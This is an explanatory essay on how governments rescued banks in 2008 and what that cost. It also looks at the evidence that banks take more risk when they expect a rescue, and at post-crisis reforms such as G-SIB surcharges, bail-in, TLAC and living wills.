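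Silva studied 1,584 commercial banks in mostly rich countries from 1999 to 2014. He measured each bank's liquidity mismatch, which is how far it used money that lenders could withdraw quickly to fund loans that it could not easily sell. When competitors' mismatch was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks), a bank increased its own by up to 28 percent. Banks copied their competitors only when those competitors were taking more risk, and the effect was strongest among banks that were already risky.

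This is good evidence that banks copy risk-taking, but not that they do it in the hope of a rescue. Silva notes that banks may instead be learning from each other, or that managers' pay may depend on how they perform relative to rivals. Simple learning doesn't fit the one-sided pattern very well, since a bank should also be able to learn from a cautious competitor. Managers' pay is harder to rule out, because a manager who falls behind in a boom may lose a bonus, while one who fails along with everyone else can blame the market.

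The size of the banks involved also fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's model poorly. Silva found that small banks copied other small banks and large banks copied large ones. *Liquidity risk in banking* (Bonfim and Kim, 2012), an early version of another study of banks' liquidity, found significant herding only among the largest banks. Farhi and Tirole's theory fits these findings better, because large banks also benefit from broad support when they get into trouble together.

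### Who lends to whom?

A bank that wanted protection might also choose lending partners likely to fail at the same time. Consistent with this, Elliott, Georg and Hazell (2021), in *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks*, found that banks in Germany tended to lend more to banks with similar business lending. They used official loan records from 2006 to 2014 to compare the business lending of about 170 commercial banks, firm by firm. An increase in similarity from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with roughly 26 to 31 percent more lending between two banks.

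Lending to a bank with similar risks does little to spread risk, because when one bank's borrowers are in trouble, its partner has the same problem. Elliott and colleagues explain why banks do it anyway by pointing to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a bank's shareholders have a stake of $5 billion, and the bank loses $3 billion when a partner fails. If the bank is otherwise healthy, the shareholders bear the whole loss. But if the bank's own loans have already wiped out their stake, the extra $3 billion falls on its lenders. Shareholders are therefore better off if the partner fails only when their own bank is failing anyway.

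None of this requires a rescue, so the German pattern can't show that banks expected one. The pattern is also much weaker when Elliott and colleagues follow the same pair of banks over time. Similar banks tended to lend more to each other, but there is less evidence that two banks lent each other more as they became more alike. A lasting feature of the pair could explain this. For example, a bank that already lends to Bavarian engineering firms may be well placed to judge another bank that does the same.

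Other studies of lending between banks suggest the opposite. *Lending relationships in the interbank market* (2009) reports that lasting relationships form between banks whose cash needs are less correlated, which lets them insure each other. If one bank's customers withdraw money before the harvest and another's withdraw it before Christmas, each bank can lend to the other when it has spare cash. *Trading partners in the interbank lending market* also finds that partners tend to need cash at different times.

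Those results could be consistent with the German ones, since two banks can lend to the same companies and still run short of cash on different days. But *Trading partners* also finds that banks with many bad loans tend to be paired with banks that have few, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that banks look for partners that will fail when they do.

### Protection without a plan

Links can also lead to rescues outside banking. When Russia tightened bank credit in early 1992, companies stopped paying their suppliers on time, and the suppliers fell behind on their own bills. Overdue debts between firms grew almost ninetyfold in about six months, according to Perotti (1998), whose work Acharya and Yorulmazer describe. The authorities feared that unpaid bills would bring down good firms along with bad ones, and the central bank roughly doubled its direct credit over three months that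 summer.

Acharya and Yorulmazer think the firms may have paid late partly to get the government to rescue them. But a factory short of cash has an obvious reason to pay late, even if its managers never think about a rescue. Thousands of such decisions created debts so entangled that the government was unwilling to let the firms fail.

Banks could end up in the same position without planning it. Twenty banks might each put 30 percent of their loans into property because it pays well, and lend to each other because that is a convenient way to manage cash. An examiner looking at any one bank might reasonably approve its accounts, but would miss the danger that all twenty could fail together. Congress's auditor found a similar problem after LTCM. Each industry's regulators were still concentrating on individual firms and markets and had neglected the connections between industries.

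## What did governments do in 2008, and what did it cost?

In 2008 the American government protected the creditors of nearly every giant financial firm that came close to failing. The main exception was Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September. Within weeks, the government was supporting the whole banking system. It eventually got most of its money back and made a cash profit on its investments in banks. But by one careful estimate, all the help was worth about $500 billion more than the government received for it at the time.

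### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was an investment bank, a firm that trades securities and borrows mainly from other financial firms instead of depositors. On March 13, 2008, it told officials that it would have to file for bankruptcy the next day unless it found new funds. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke testified that Bear Stearns's sudden failure would probably have caused a "chaotic unwinding" of positions in important markets and could have severely shaken confidence (Federal Reserve, 2008).

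On Friday, March 14, the Fed lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion against assets worth $13.8 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*. The Fed used Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to firms other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The loan could have run for 28 days, but lenders kept withdrawing their money. By that evening, officials had told the firm's chief executive to find a buyer before Monday, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*.

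JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns that weekend but did not want some of its mortgage assets. The New York Fed therefore lent $28.82 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane, which took over those assets. JPMorgan agreed to bear roughly the first billion dollars of losses, and the public bore the risk of any further loss. In a letter quoted in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, Treasury secretary Henry Paulson accepted that any loss might reduce the earnings the Fed passes to the Treasury. The New York Fed (2012) later announced that its loan had been repaid in full with interest. Bear Stearns's creditors lost nothing, and its shareholders got about $10 a share for stock that had traded above $150 in early 2007.

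### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the clearest case of an implicit guarantee. Congress created them to make mortgages easier to get, but private shareholders owned them. They bought home loans from lenders, bundled them into securities, and promised investors full payment even if homeowners defaulted. They also borrowed to buy mortgages that they kept. By September 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt.

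Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's securities carried a statement that they were not obligations of the United States government, but investors expected the government to back them anyway. Frame, Fuster and colleagues (2015), in *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, point to the companies' legal privileges, which included a credit line at the Treasury, and to two earlier occasions when the government had helped similar firms in trouble. The companies could borrow at rates 20 to 40 basis points lower than their own finances would have justified.

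Homebuyers got part of this saving through lower mortgage rates, which made the arrangement politically hard to change. Some officials at the Fed and the Treasury wanted a legal procedure that could impose losses on the companies' bondholders, so that bondholders would lend more carefully. Many legislators feared that such a procedure would make mortgages more expensive, and Congress did not create one until July 2008.

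The companies also had very little capital. The law required only 0.45 percent against the mortgage securities they had guaranteed for other investors. A company that guaranteed $100 billion of mortgages could have as little as $450 million to cover losses. If 1 percent of the loans defaulted and each lost half its value, the $500 million loss would exceed that capital. By mid-2008 the two companies' combined capital was about 1 percent of their exposure, and house prices were falling across the country.

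In July Paulson asked Congress for the power to invest in the companies without limit. He told senators that if people know you have a bazooka, "you may not have to take it out." He hoped a strong enough promise would calm lenders without costing anything. Congress gave him the power at the end of the month, and he had to use it less than six weeks later.

Officials worried that new mortgage lending would dry up. Banks and insurers also held huge amounts of the companies' securities and used them as collateral for short-term loans. Foreign central banks and other official bodies held almost $1 trillion of them. Because so many investors assumed that the government backed these securities, a default could have raised doubts about the government's own debt, which gave officials another reason to honour the implicit guarantee.

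On September 6 the companies' regulator took control of both under a procedure called conservatorship, which kept them operating. The Treasury promised enough capital to keep their assets from falling below their debts, and eventually put in $187.5 billion. In return it received shares paying a 10 percent dividend and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock. The chief executives lost their jobs and existing shareholders lost almost all of their investment, but all bondholders were protected from losses, including those with subordinated debt.

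### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, had $691 billion in assets in late 2007, against $395 billion for Bear Stearns, according to Brewer and Jagtiani. Size alone therefore can't explain why Bear Stearns got help and Lehman did not. Lehman had lost heavily on property, and by Friday, September 12, a run had left it with almost no cash. Officials spent the weekend trying to sell it. The British bank Barclays nearly bought it, but British regulators would not approve the deal without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two to organise. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

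The Fed lent enough to keep Lehman's New York trading subsidiary open for a few more days, until Barclays bought part of it. The Fed did not lend to the parent company, whose shareholders lost everything and whose unsecured creditors took heavy losses.

Lehman's failure was the closest thing to a test of the government's threat to let a very large firm fail. Lenders had doubted the threat because they thought such a failure would do too much damage. Duffie (2018), in *Prone to Fail*, argues that they were right about the damage. Bankruptcy normally freezes claims on a firm while a court sorts them out. But American law exempts derivatives and repos (short-term loans secured by securities), so the firms on the other side can cancel their contracts at once and keep the collateral. There was no safe way to close a firm with so many of these contracts. Creditors' surprise that the government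 had let Lehman fail also made the panic worse.

Money and Banking's article, written by economists sceptical of a rescue, seriously questions how much of the later damage Lehman caused. By the end of July, a New York University measure of the capital American financial firms would lack in a crisis had passed $900 billion, more than all the capital of the 25 largest American-chartered banks. Lehman wasn't among the ten firms with the biggest shortfalls, and several others would probably have needed help soon even if the government had saved Lehman.

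Still, Lehman's bankruptcy probably made the crisis considerably worse, judging by the sudden rise in borrowing costs that followed. Duffie's argument requires only that, not that Lehman caused the whole crisis. The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a large firm failed in calmer markets, or after the authorities had prepared for the failure.

### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

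Bernanke and other officials later insisted that they had wanted to save Lehman but lacked the legal power. Section 13(3) required any loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Federal Reserve bank making it. Officials took this to mean that the Fed could not accept a significant risk of loss, and they maintained that Lehman had too little collateral for the loan it needed. In 2010 Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that saving the firm would have meant "breaking the law".

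The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), starting from the firm's accounts. At realistic prices, Lehman had assets of about $570 billion and owed about the same. But $115 billion of its debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so it would have needed only $455 billion even if every other creditor had demanded payment at once. Paying off its secured lenders would have released the assets they held as collateral, and Lehman could then have pledged all $570 billion to the Fed.

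Ball thinks a total run was unlikely and estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to stay open for several weeks or months. The bank had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme for investment banks would have accepted as collateral.

He also examined records of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy and found no sign that a lack of legal authority had deterred them. Eight days after Lehman failed, Bernanke told Congress that officials had "declined to commit public funds", partly because investors had had time to protect themselves. He did not mention collateral, and first gave the legal explanation two weeks later. He has since said he regrets not being more straightforward in his first testimony. When the commission asked for the dollar size of the collateral shortfall, he didn't provide it.

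The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from the lending programme, though within a week it let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. Ball concludes that Paulson largely made the decision to let Lehman fail, that political opposition to bailouts influenced it, and that officials underestimated the damage.

Money and Banking replies that a firm can have enough collateral and still be insolvent. Ball estimates that Lehman's assets exceeded its debts by up to $13 billion or fell short by up to $2 billion. Money and Banking prefers the estimate by Cline and Gagnon, who put the shortfall at $100 billion to $200 billion. If they are right, Lehman's assets might not have covered Ball's worst case of $455 billion, but could still have covered the $88 billion he considers realistic.

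The article's stronger objection is that a loan would have been unwise. A secured loan to an insolvent firm lets short-term lenders get repaid and leaves less for other creditors. And if the Fed were known to lend to insolvent firms, healthy firms would avoid borrowing from it for fear of looking insolvent.

Ball's legal argument is stronger. The law at the time did not require the borrower to be solvent, and officials never produced figures to support their claim. But the word "satisfaction" gave the Fed wide discretion, so it could probably have lawfully made or refused the loan. Whether a loan would have saved Lehman or only delayed its failure remains uncertain.

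### From AIG to the whole banking system

On September 16, one day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed opened an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG (Federal Reserve, *Support for specific institutions*). AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. As the securities fell in value, AIG had to hand over more collateral than it could raise. If AIG had failed, the banks would have lost that protection during a panic.

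The government took a stake of nearly 80 percent in AIG, so AIG's shareholders lost most of what they owned. The banks on the other side of its contracts did far better. In November the New York Fed lent $24.3 billion to another new company, which bought many of the securities AIG had insured. Counting the collateral they already held, the banks received full face value for those securities.

On September 25 the Office of Thrift Supervision closed Washington Mutual, a bank it supervised, and the FDIC sold the bank's business to JPMorgan. The sale protected depositors but left bondholders, like Lehman's creditors, with heavy losses. Lenders then began to pull their money out of Wachovia, a bigger bank, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy it a week later.

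By then Paulson had asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The House of Representatives rejected the plan, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), on October 3. The Treasury soon decided to put capital into the banks instead, because buying assets at a fair price would give a bank cash without covering its losses, while new capital absorbs losses directly.

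The Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 institutions through this part of TARP, including $25 billion each in JPMorgan and Wells Fargo and $10 billion each in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. It bought preferred shares, which receive dividends before ordinary shares do. These shares paid 5 percent a year for the first five years and 9 percent after that. The Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. The banks' existing shareholders had to share future gains but kept most of their ownership.

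The FDIC protected the banks' depositors and other lenders. In October 2008 the deposit insurance limit rose from $100,000 to $250,000. The FDIC also guaranteed newly issued bank debt for a fee and fully insured the accounts that businesses use for daily payments. If it lost money on these guarantees, the law required it to charge the surviving banks, so taxpayers would pay only if those banks could not.

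Two of the largest banks soon needed more help. In November the Treasury put another $20 billion into Citigroup, and federal agencies agreed to share losses on about $300 billion of its assets. In January 2009 Bank of America, which was absorbing large losses at Merrill Lynch, received another $20 billion. Creditors of both banks took no losses, but Citigroup's shareholders were severely diluted when the government later exchanged some of its preferred shares in the bank for common shares.

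### Royal Bank of Scotland

The British government faced the same decision about Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), whose assets were larger than Britain's annual output. Alistair Darling, then finance minister, recalled that on October 7 the bank's chairman told him RBS could last only a few more hours. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank over the next fourteen months and came to own more than 80 percent of it. RBS's creditors lost nothing, while its shareholders lost most of their investment.

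By May 2025, when the government sold its last shares, it had recovered about £35 billion, leaving a cash loss of roughly £10.5 billion before interest on the money it had borrowed. Bhardwaj, in *If the AI bubble does burst*, gives an official cost of £23 billion for all the British bank rescues and compares it with $498 billion for the United States. However, the British figure is based on money paid out and recovered, while the American one measures the value of the help when the government gave it.

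### Ways to count the cost

Suppose a government pays $100 billion for shares in a failing bank. It has an 80 percent chance of getting $110 billion back and a 20 percent chance of getting only $30 billion, so on average it will recover $94 billion. Private investors would pay less than that for the same shares, because they would have to wait for the money and any loss would come when the economy was already in trouble. If they would pay $80 billion, the government has given away $20 billion on the day of the rescue, even though it has an 80 percent chance of later reporting a $10 billion profit.

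*The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas 2019) uses the first of these measures, fair value, which is what the government gave minus the market value of what it received. The table compares the estimates, in billions of dollars, with how the two largest programmes turned out.

| Programme | Cost at fair value | Final or later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 311 | Gain of 58 by 2014 |
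| TARP | 90 | Cost of 31 |
| Federal Housing Administration | 60 | – |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | 21 | – |
| FDIC guarantees | 10 | – |
| Small Business Lending Fund | 6 | – |
| Total | 498 | – |

The journal version, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas 2019), puts the total cost at about 3.5 percent of American output in 2009. More than three-fifths of it came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Another $60 billion came from a government agency that insures mortgages, though some people would not call covering its losses a bailout. Rescuing banks was a much smaller part of the cost than the public argument might suggest. TARP, the Fed's emergency lending and the FDIC guarantees together cost $121 billion, including aid to AIG and carmakers.

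Lucas's $90 billion figure for TARP rests partly on an assumption. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated a cost of $64 billion on the first $248 billion paid out, or about 26 cents per dollar. Lucas assumed that officials at the time expected to spend another $100 billion, and applied the same rate to that amount. A separate estimate for a congressional panel put the cost of the early payments at $78 billion, so the budget office's figure was probably not far off.

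Lost output is a far larger cost. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the crisis had cost the United States between $6 trillion and $14 trillion. The rescues can't simply be blamed for this loss, since output might have fallen further without them, but cheap borrowing based on an expected rescue may have helped cause the crisis. Duffie notes that the combined assets of nine of the largest banks and investment banks tripled in the decade before it. Nobody can reliably estimate what fraction of the loss the guarantee caused, but even a twentieth of the lower estimate would be $300 billion.

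### Did the rescues make a profit?

In 2012 President Obama said that the government had recovered "every dime used to rescue the banks". In cash terms, that was true of the money invested in banks through TARP. In its final report, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) found that the government gained $16 billion on its main bank investments and $8 billion on its extra support for Citigroup and Bank of America. Aid to AIG cost $15 billion, aid to the car industry $12 billion, and programmes to prevent foreclosures $31 billion. TARP as a whole paid out $444 billion, at a net cost of $31 billion.

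These results were near the good end of the range officials had expected. HousingWire reported in March 2010 that the budget office's estimate of TARP's cost had once been as high as $356 billion. The government still took the risk of large losses, and its cash profit leaves out what a private investor would have charged for taking that risk.

One private deal gives an idea of that price. Three weeks before the Treasury announced its bank investments, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs. Berkshire got a 10 percent dividend and the right to buy another $5 billion of shares at a fixed price. The Treasury invested $10 billion in the same bank and accepted a 5 percent dividend and the right to buy only $1.5 billion of shares. Conditions had changed in those three weeks, and Goldman may have valued Buffett's reputation, but these factors don't easily explain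 such a large difference in terms.

The cash profit on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is also misleading. For several years, the companies often paid the Treasury its dividends with money they had just drawn from it. More importantly, the profit doesn't reflect how badly things could have gone. In 2006, Lucas and McDonald estimated that the government's implicit guarantee of the two companies would cost about $8 billion over ten years. By the time of the rescue, the cost was $311 billion. The earlier estimate was based on how small the chance of disaster looked in a calm market.

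Some people will object to measuring the cost at market prices, because a government can wait out a panic more easily than most investors and its rescue may itself raise the value of what it buys. Lucas answers that taxpayers still bear the risk, through higher taxes or lower spending if the rescue loses money. This argument seems right when the question is how much the rescued firms received, but society was not necessarily worse off by the same amount.

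According to Lucas, Veronesi and Zingales estimated that the October 2008 support for the largest banks raised the value of those banks' shares and debt by $131 billion and cost taxpayers $25 billion to $47 billion. The support created more value than it cost because it made expensive bankruptcies less likely. Bondholders of Citigroup and the investment banks gained the most, while JPMorgan's shareholders lost. Across all the rescues, Lucas finds that unsecured creditors gained most directly, especially those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders usually have little left to save by the time a rescue comes, and they have already benefited from years of cheap borrowing.

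### Risk-taking after a rescue

A rescue could make a bank more careful, because it now has a future worth protecting, or less careful, because it expects to be rescued again. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) tested this with 521 publicly traded American banks, of which 416 applied for TARP capital. The government approved 329 of the applicants. The study compared how approved and rejected banks changed after the decision, controlling for their finances and local demand for loans.

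Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than rejected ones, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with rejected banks. They also moved money from Treasury bonds into riskier securities. Compared with rejected banks, their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6 percent, but their estimated default risk rose by 21.4 percent. Most of the extra risk came from choosing riskier assets within the same broad categories. Capital rules often treat safe and risky loans in a category alike, so the banks looked safer by the official ratios.

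The government may have approved banks that were already likely to become riskier. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by comparing similar banks and by studying approvals that political connections made more likely. Their most useful comparison involves 51 banks that won approval but did not take the money. These banks took on extra risk much as the recipients did, so neither the cash nor its conditions can be the main cause. Approval itself may have led banks and their lenders to expect that the government would protect them again.

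Their main sample leaves out the 17 largest banks, which were the ones people considered too big to fail. Adding them back does not change the results much. The increase in risk was greater at larger banks. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, also finds that bailouts encourage risk-taking, according to Esade's *Risky business*.

Evidence from Germany suggests that the form of a rescue matters. Berger and colleagues, whose work Duchin and Sosyura review, found that German banks generally took less risk after compulsory capital support, though the effect was weak during crises. German support went to the weakest banks and brought close supervision, whereas approval for support in the United States was more like a public vote of confidence in the bank.

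### Larger banks after the crisis

Several of the rescues worsened the problem by making large banks larger. JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns and most of Washington Mutual, and Bank of America took over Merrill Lynch. Wells Fargo's assets grew from about $575 billion at the end of 2007 to $1.3 trillion a year later, mainly because it bought Wachovia. Brewer and Jagtiani warn that the assisted mergers also extended the guarantee beyond ordinary banking, since investment banks' trading businesses now belonged to banks that lenders expected the government to protect.

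Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley stayed independent but became bank holding companies in September, which gave them more secure access to the Fed's support. None of the five largest American investment banks at the start of 2008 remained outside the banking system by the end of January 2009.

A merger was attractive during a crisis because a healthy bank could take over a failing firm's contracts and customers in one weekend, with less public money than a full rescue would need. Officials could not safely close a firm that large, so they often had to merge it into another, which made the other firm bigger.

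## How do the reforms try to make a large bank safe to close?

After 2008, governments tried to make it possible for a large bank to fail without a public rescue or the loss of services its customers need. Under this approach, shareholders and long-term bondholders bear the losses, while the parts of the group that hold deposits and make payments stay open. Regulators had no such method when Continental Illinois got into trouble in 1984.

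Other reforms make failure rarer. Banks must hold more capital, and American regulators run yearly stress tests to estimate what each large bank would lose in a hypothetical deep recession, then use the results to set part of its capital requirement. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff memo, reports that large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion. The biggest banks also face a capital surcharge that rises with the damage their failure could do.

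### Scoring the damage

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, lists the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* gives four requirements for G-SIBs: extra capital, enough debt that can absorb losses, a plan for their own failure, and stricter supervision of how they manage risk.

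The extra capital depends on a score, which the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains. The score has five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. For each category, regulators calculate the bank's share of a total for large banks worldwide, and each percentage point of that share adds 20 points to the score.

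Suppose a bank's shares are 4 percent for size, 3 for links, 2 for services, 5 for complexity and 2 for cross-border business. Its score is 320, so its surcharge is 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If it takes on enough derivatives to raise its complexity share to 6 percent, its score rises to 340 and its surcharge to 2 percent. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need another $5 billion of capital.

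The table shows the international surcharges and the FSB's November 2026 list, as reported in 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news article.

| Score | Surcharge | Number of banks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 | Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 | Goldman Sachs, Barclays, UBS |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 | Bank of America, Citigroup, HSBC, BNP Paribas, ICBC |
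| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 | – |

The bank keeps the surcharge money and can use it to cover losses, so the surcharge isn't a tax. It is costly only because shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders do. The Federal Reserve based its version on expected damage, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. If one bank's failure would do four times as much harm as another's, that bank should have enough capital to make its failure a quarter as likely. Nobody can measure the chance or the harm precisely, so the surcharge percentages are partly a matter of judgment.

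American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. The second score replaces the category for hard-to-replace services with short-term wholesale funding, the kind that professional lenders withdrew from Continental Illinois. It also doubles the points for the other categories, according to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* by the Financial Services Forum, the trade group for the largest American banks. The second score produces the higher surcharge for all eight American G-SIBs.

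Banks can manipulate these scores to some extent. Much of the data comes from a single day, December 31, and studies cited by the Federal Reserve found that some G-SIBs cut back their derivatives and short-term lending at the end of the year. The Federal Reserve has proposed using averages over the year instead, and estimates that this would raise American banks' scores by only 2 or 3 percent.

### Turning bonds into shares

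Bail-in means covering a failing bank's losses by writing down its debt or converting that debt into shares. Suppose a banking group has assets of 1,000. Its operating banks, which serve customers, owe 800 to depositors and short-term lenders. Their parent company, which does little besides own them, has issued 120 of long-term bonds. The remaining 80 is shareholders' equity. The group then loses 100 on bad loans.

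| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Deposits and short-term debt | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Parent company's bonds | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Equity | 80 | −20 | 80 |

The loss wipes out the old shareholders' 80 and leaves a gap of 20. The authorities write off 20 of the bonds to fill it. They turn another 80 into new shares, which restores the group's equity to 80, and leave the last 20 as debt. The bondholders now own the bank. Depositors and short-term lenders have lost nothing, and the operating banks stayed open throughout.

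The bad loans are in the operating banks, so the loss has to be passed up to the parent. In this example, the parent had used the money it raised to buy shares in the operating banks for 80 and to lend them 120. When the banks lose 100, the parent converts 100 of its loans to them into equity. This makes the banks sound again, but the parent's assets are now worth 100 against 120 of bonds, so the parent fails. The authorities then need to take over only the parent, an approach they call single point of entry.

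Bondholders in the example recover 100 of their 120 if the new shares are worth their book value. Shares in a bank that has just failed may well sell for half their book value, and the bondholders would then recover only 60. They lose money either way, and the prospect of a loss should restore some market discipline.

The bonds have to cover the loss and then rebuild the bank's equity. This group has 200 of bonds and equity, so it can lose 120 and still have 80 of equity. If it lost 180, depositors would still be covered on paper, but the reopened bank would have only 20 of equity against 820 of assets, and few lenders would trust it.

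G-SIBs must therefore have a minimum amount of equity and suitable long-term debt, known as total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC). The main requirement is 18 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus buffers. In the United States, long-term debt alone must equal at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets plus the surcharge. Deposits and debts due within a year don't count, because depositors and short-term lenders could withdraw their money before a bail-in and would have good reason to if they expected one. The Federal Reserve puts the total requirement for the eight American G-SIBs at about $1.79 trillion, and the minimum for long-term debt alone at $717 billion.

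### Legal powers and preparation

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest American banks to write living wills, plans for their own rapid and orderly failure. Regulators can order a bank to sell businesses if they do not find its plan credible (Wall 2016).

Preparing the plan may matter more than the finished document. A trading unit in London might depend on software owned by a subsidiary in New York and on staff employed by a third company in the group. If any of them went bankrupt, the others might have to stop work. A bank that finds such dependencies while it is healthy can change its contracts or move the software.

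Living wills have to work under ordinary bankruptcy law. For cases where bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, Dodd-Frank provides another procedure, the orderly liquidation authority. The Treasury secretary can place a failing financial group under the FDIC's control, with much the same approvals as the 1991 law required for its systemic-risk exception. The FDIC must remove the managers responsible for the failure and make shareholders and unsecured creditors bear the losses. It can borrow from the Treasury to keep the business running, but must repay the money from the group's assets or, if those fall short, from a levy on other large financial firms.

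Dodd-Frank also stopped the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to lend to a single failing firm, as it had done with Bear Stearns and AIG. Emergency lending programmes must now be open to many firms.

Derivatives need separate rules because Lehman's trading partners could cancel their contracts as soon as it failed. Under the orderly liquidation authority, a failed firm's partners have to wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day, which gives the FDIC time to move the contracts to a solvent company. Many contracts with a group's operating banks also used to let the other side cancel if the parent failed. Such cancellations would have ruined a single-point-of-entry resolution, in which the parent fails so that the operating banks can keep running. American regulators have since made G-SIBs remove or limit these terms.

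Britain's ring-fencing rules, which took effect in 2019, also required the country's largest banks to put household and small-business banking into a legally separate company, with its own capital and limits on its dealings with the rest of the group. If the group's investment bank fails, the authorities can close it and keep the ring-fenced bank open.

Ring-fencing does not help if the ordinary bank itself gets into trouble. Wall makes a similar point about American proposals to return to smaller, simpler banks. Officials rescued Continental even though it had no large investment bank and the market for the derivatives that worry regulators today had barely begun. Its assets were about 1.1 percent of American output, well under the 2 percent cap that the economist Simon Johnson has proposed.

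Closing a firm normally punishes the people who owned, ran and financed it, and also stops its services. Bail-in, living wills and the rules on derivatives separate the two effects. Owners can lose their shares, managers their jobs and bondholders their money while customers keep using their accounts. This works only if someone has agreed in advance to bear the losses and the services can run without the failed company.

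### Continental Illinois under the new rules

IFLR's *Assessing Continental's resiliency under new loss absorption rules*, an article by three lawyers, uses the bank's 1984 accounts to check roughly whether Continental would have needed public money if it had met today's requirements. Continental had $39.6 billion of assets, or $33.8 billion after risk weighting. Applying the 18 percent minimum, a 2.5 percent buffer and a 1 percent surcharge, the lawyers concluded that it would have needed $7.26 billion of loss-absorbing capacity.

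The lawyers compare this with the size of the rescue. Continental had $1.73 billion of capital, and the FDIC took over loans on which borrowers owed $5.2 billion. The total, $6.93 billion, is about $330 million less than the new rules would have required. They conclude that Continental could have covered its losses and rebuilt its capital without a bailout.

That margin is thin, but the comparison overstates the losses because it treats every dollar of those loans as worthless. The FDIC eventually lost $1.1 billion. If the $1.73 billion of capital was also lost, the total was a little under $3 billion. Continental would then have had more than $4 billion left to start again with, about 13 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

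The replay is less convincing about the run. The lawyers assume that new capital would have stopped it, but in 1984 lenders kept leaving even after the FDIC gave its guarantee. A bail-in offers short-term lenders less protection than that guarantee did. To stay, they would have to believe that the authorities had found all the bad loans and that the bonds were enough to cover them. But a bank with that much long-term funding might never have alarmed its lenders so badly.

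The legal arrangements have clearly improved. In 1984 the parent company's bondholders escaped losses by accident, but today a parent's bonds are meant partly to absorb losses.

### Where a resolution could go wrong

Wall's main worry is that several large banks could fail at once. In 1984, some other big banks had lent even more to Latin America, relative to their size, than Continental had. Johnson argues that Citibank would have been insolvent if it had promptly recognised its losses on those loans. A bail-in that would be manageable at one bank could frighten lenders to five others with similar loans.

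The usual reply is that every G-SIB has its own bonds to absorb losses, so one bank's failure doesn't use up another's protection. Rules also discourage banks from holding each other's loss-absorbing debt, so the losses should fall mostly on investors such as pension funds and insurers, who cannot demand their money back at once. These are improvements on 2008. But after the first bail-in, investors may refuse to buy new bonds from any bank, and weak banks would then struggle to replace maturing bonds. The system looks much better suited to the failure of one badly run bank than to a general collapse in property prices.

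Foreign authorities may not cooperate. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks with large cross-border businesses can be harder and more expensive to resolve. Suppose a banking group has 100 units of spare cash, 60 in its American bank and 40 in its British one. The American bank needs 80 and the British bank needs 20. The group has enough for both, but if the British authorities refuse to let any cash leave, the American bank is 20 short. They might refuse simply because they expect the American authorities to do the same.

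Single point of entry reduces this danger because the foreign operating banks stay open, so their regulators have less reason to seize anything. Regulators from the main countries also meet in advance to review each group's plan, and parent companies place some loss-absorbing debt with their important foreign subsidiaries. That debt reassures the host country, but if it is committed to a subsidiary in London, it can't cover a loss in New York.

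Even a bank with plenty of capital can run out of cash. If the invented group had a run as large as Continental's, it would lose about 30 percent of its funding, or 240 of its 800 in deposits and short-term debt. In the first thirty days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the group's assets, or 100, from the Treasury. The operating banks would have to raise the rest by selling government bonds or borrowing from the central bank against good collateral.

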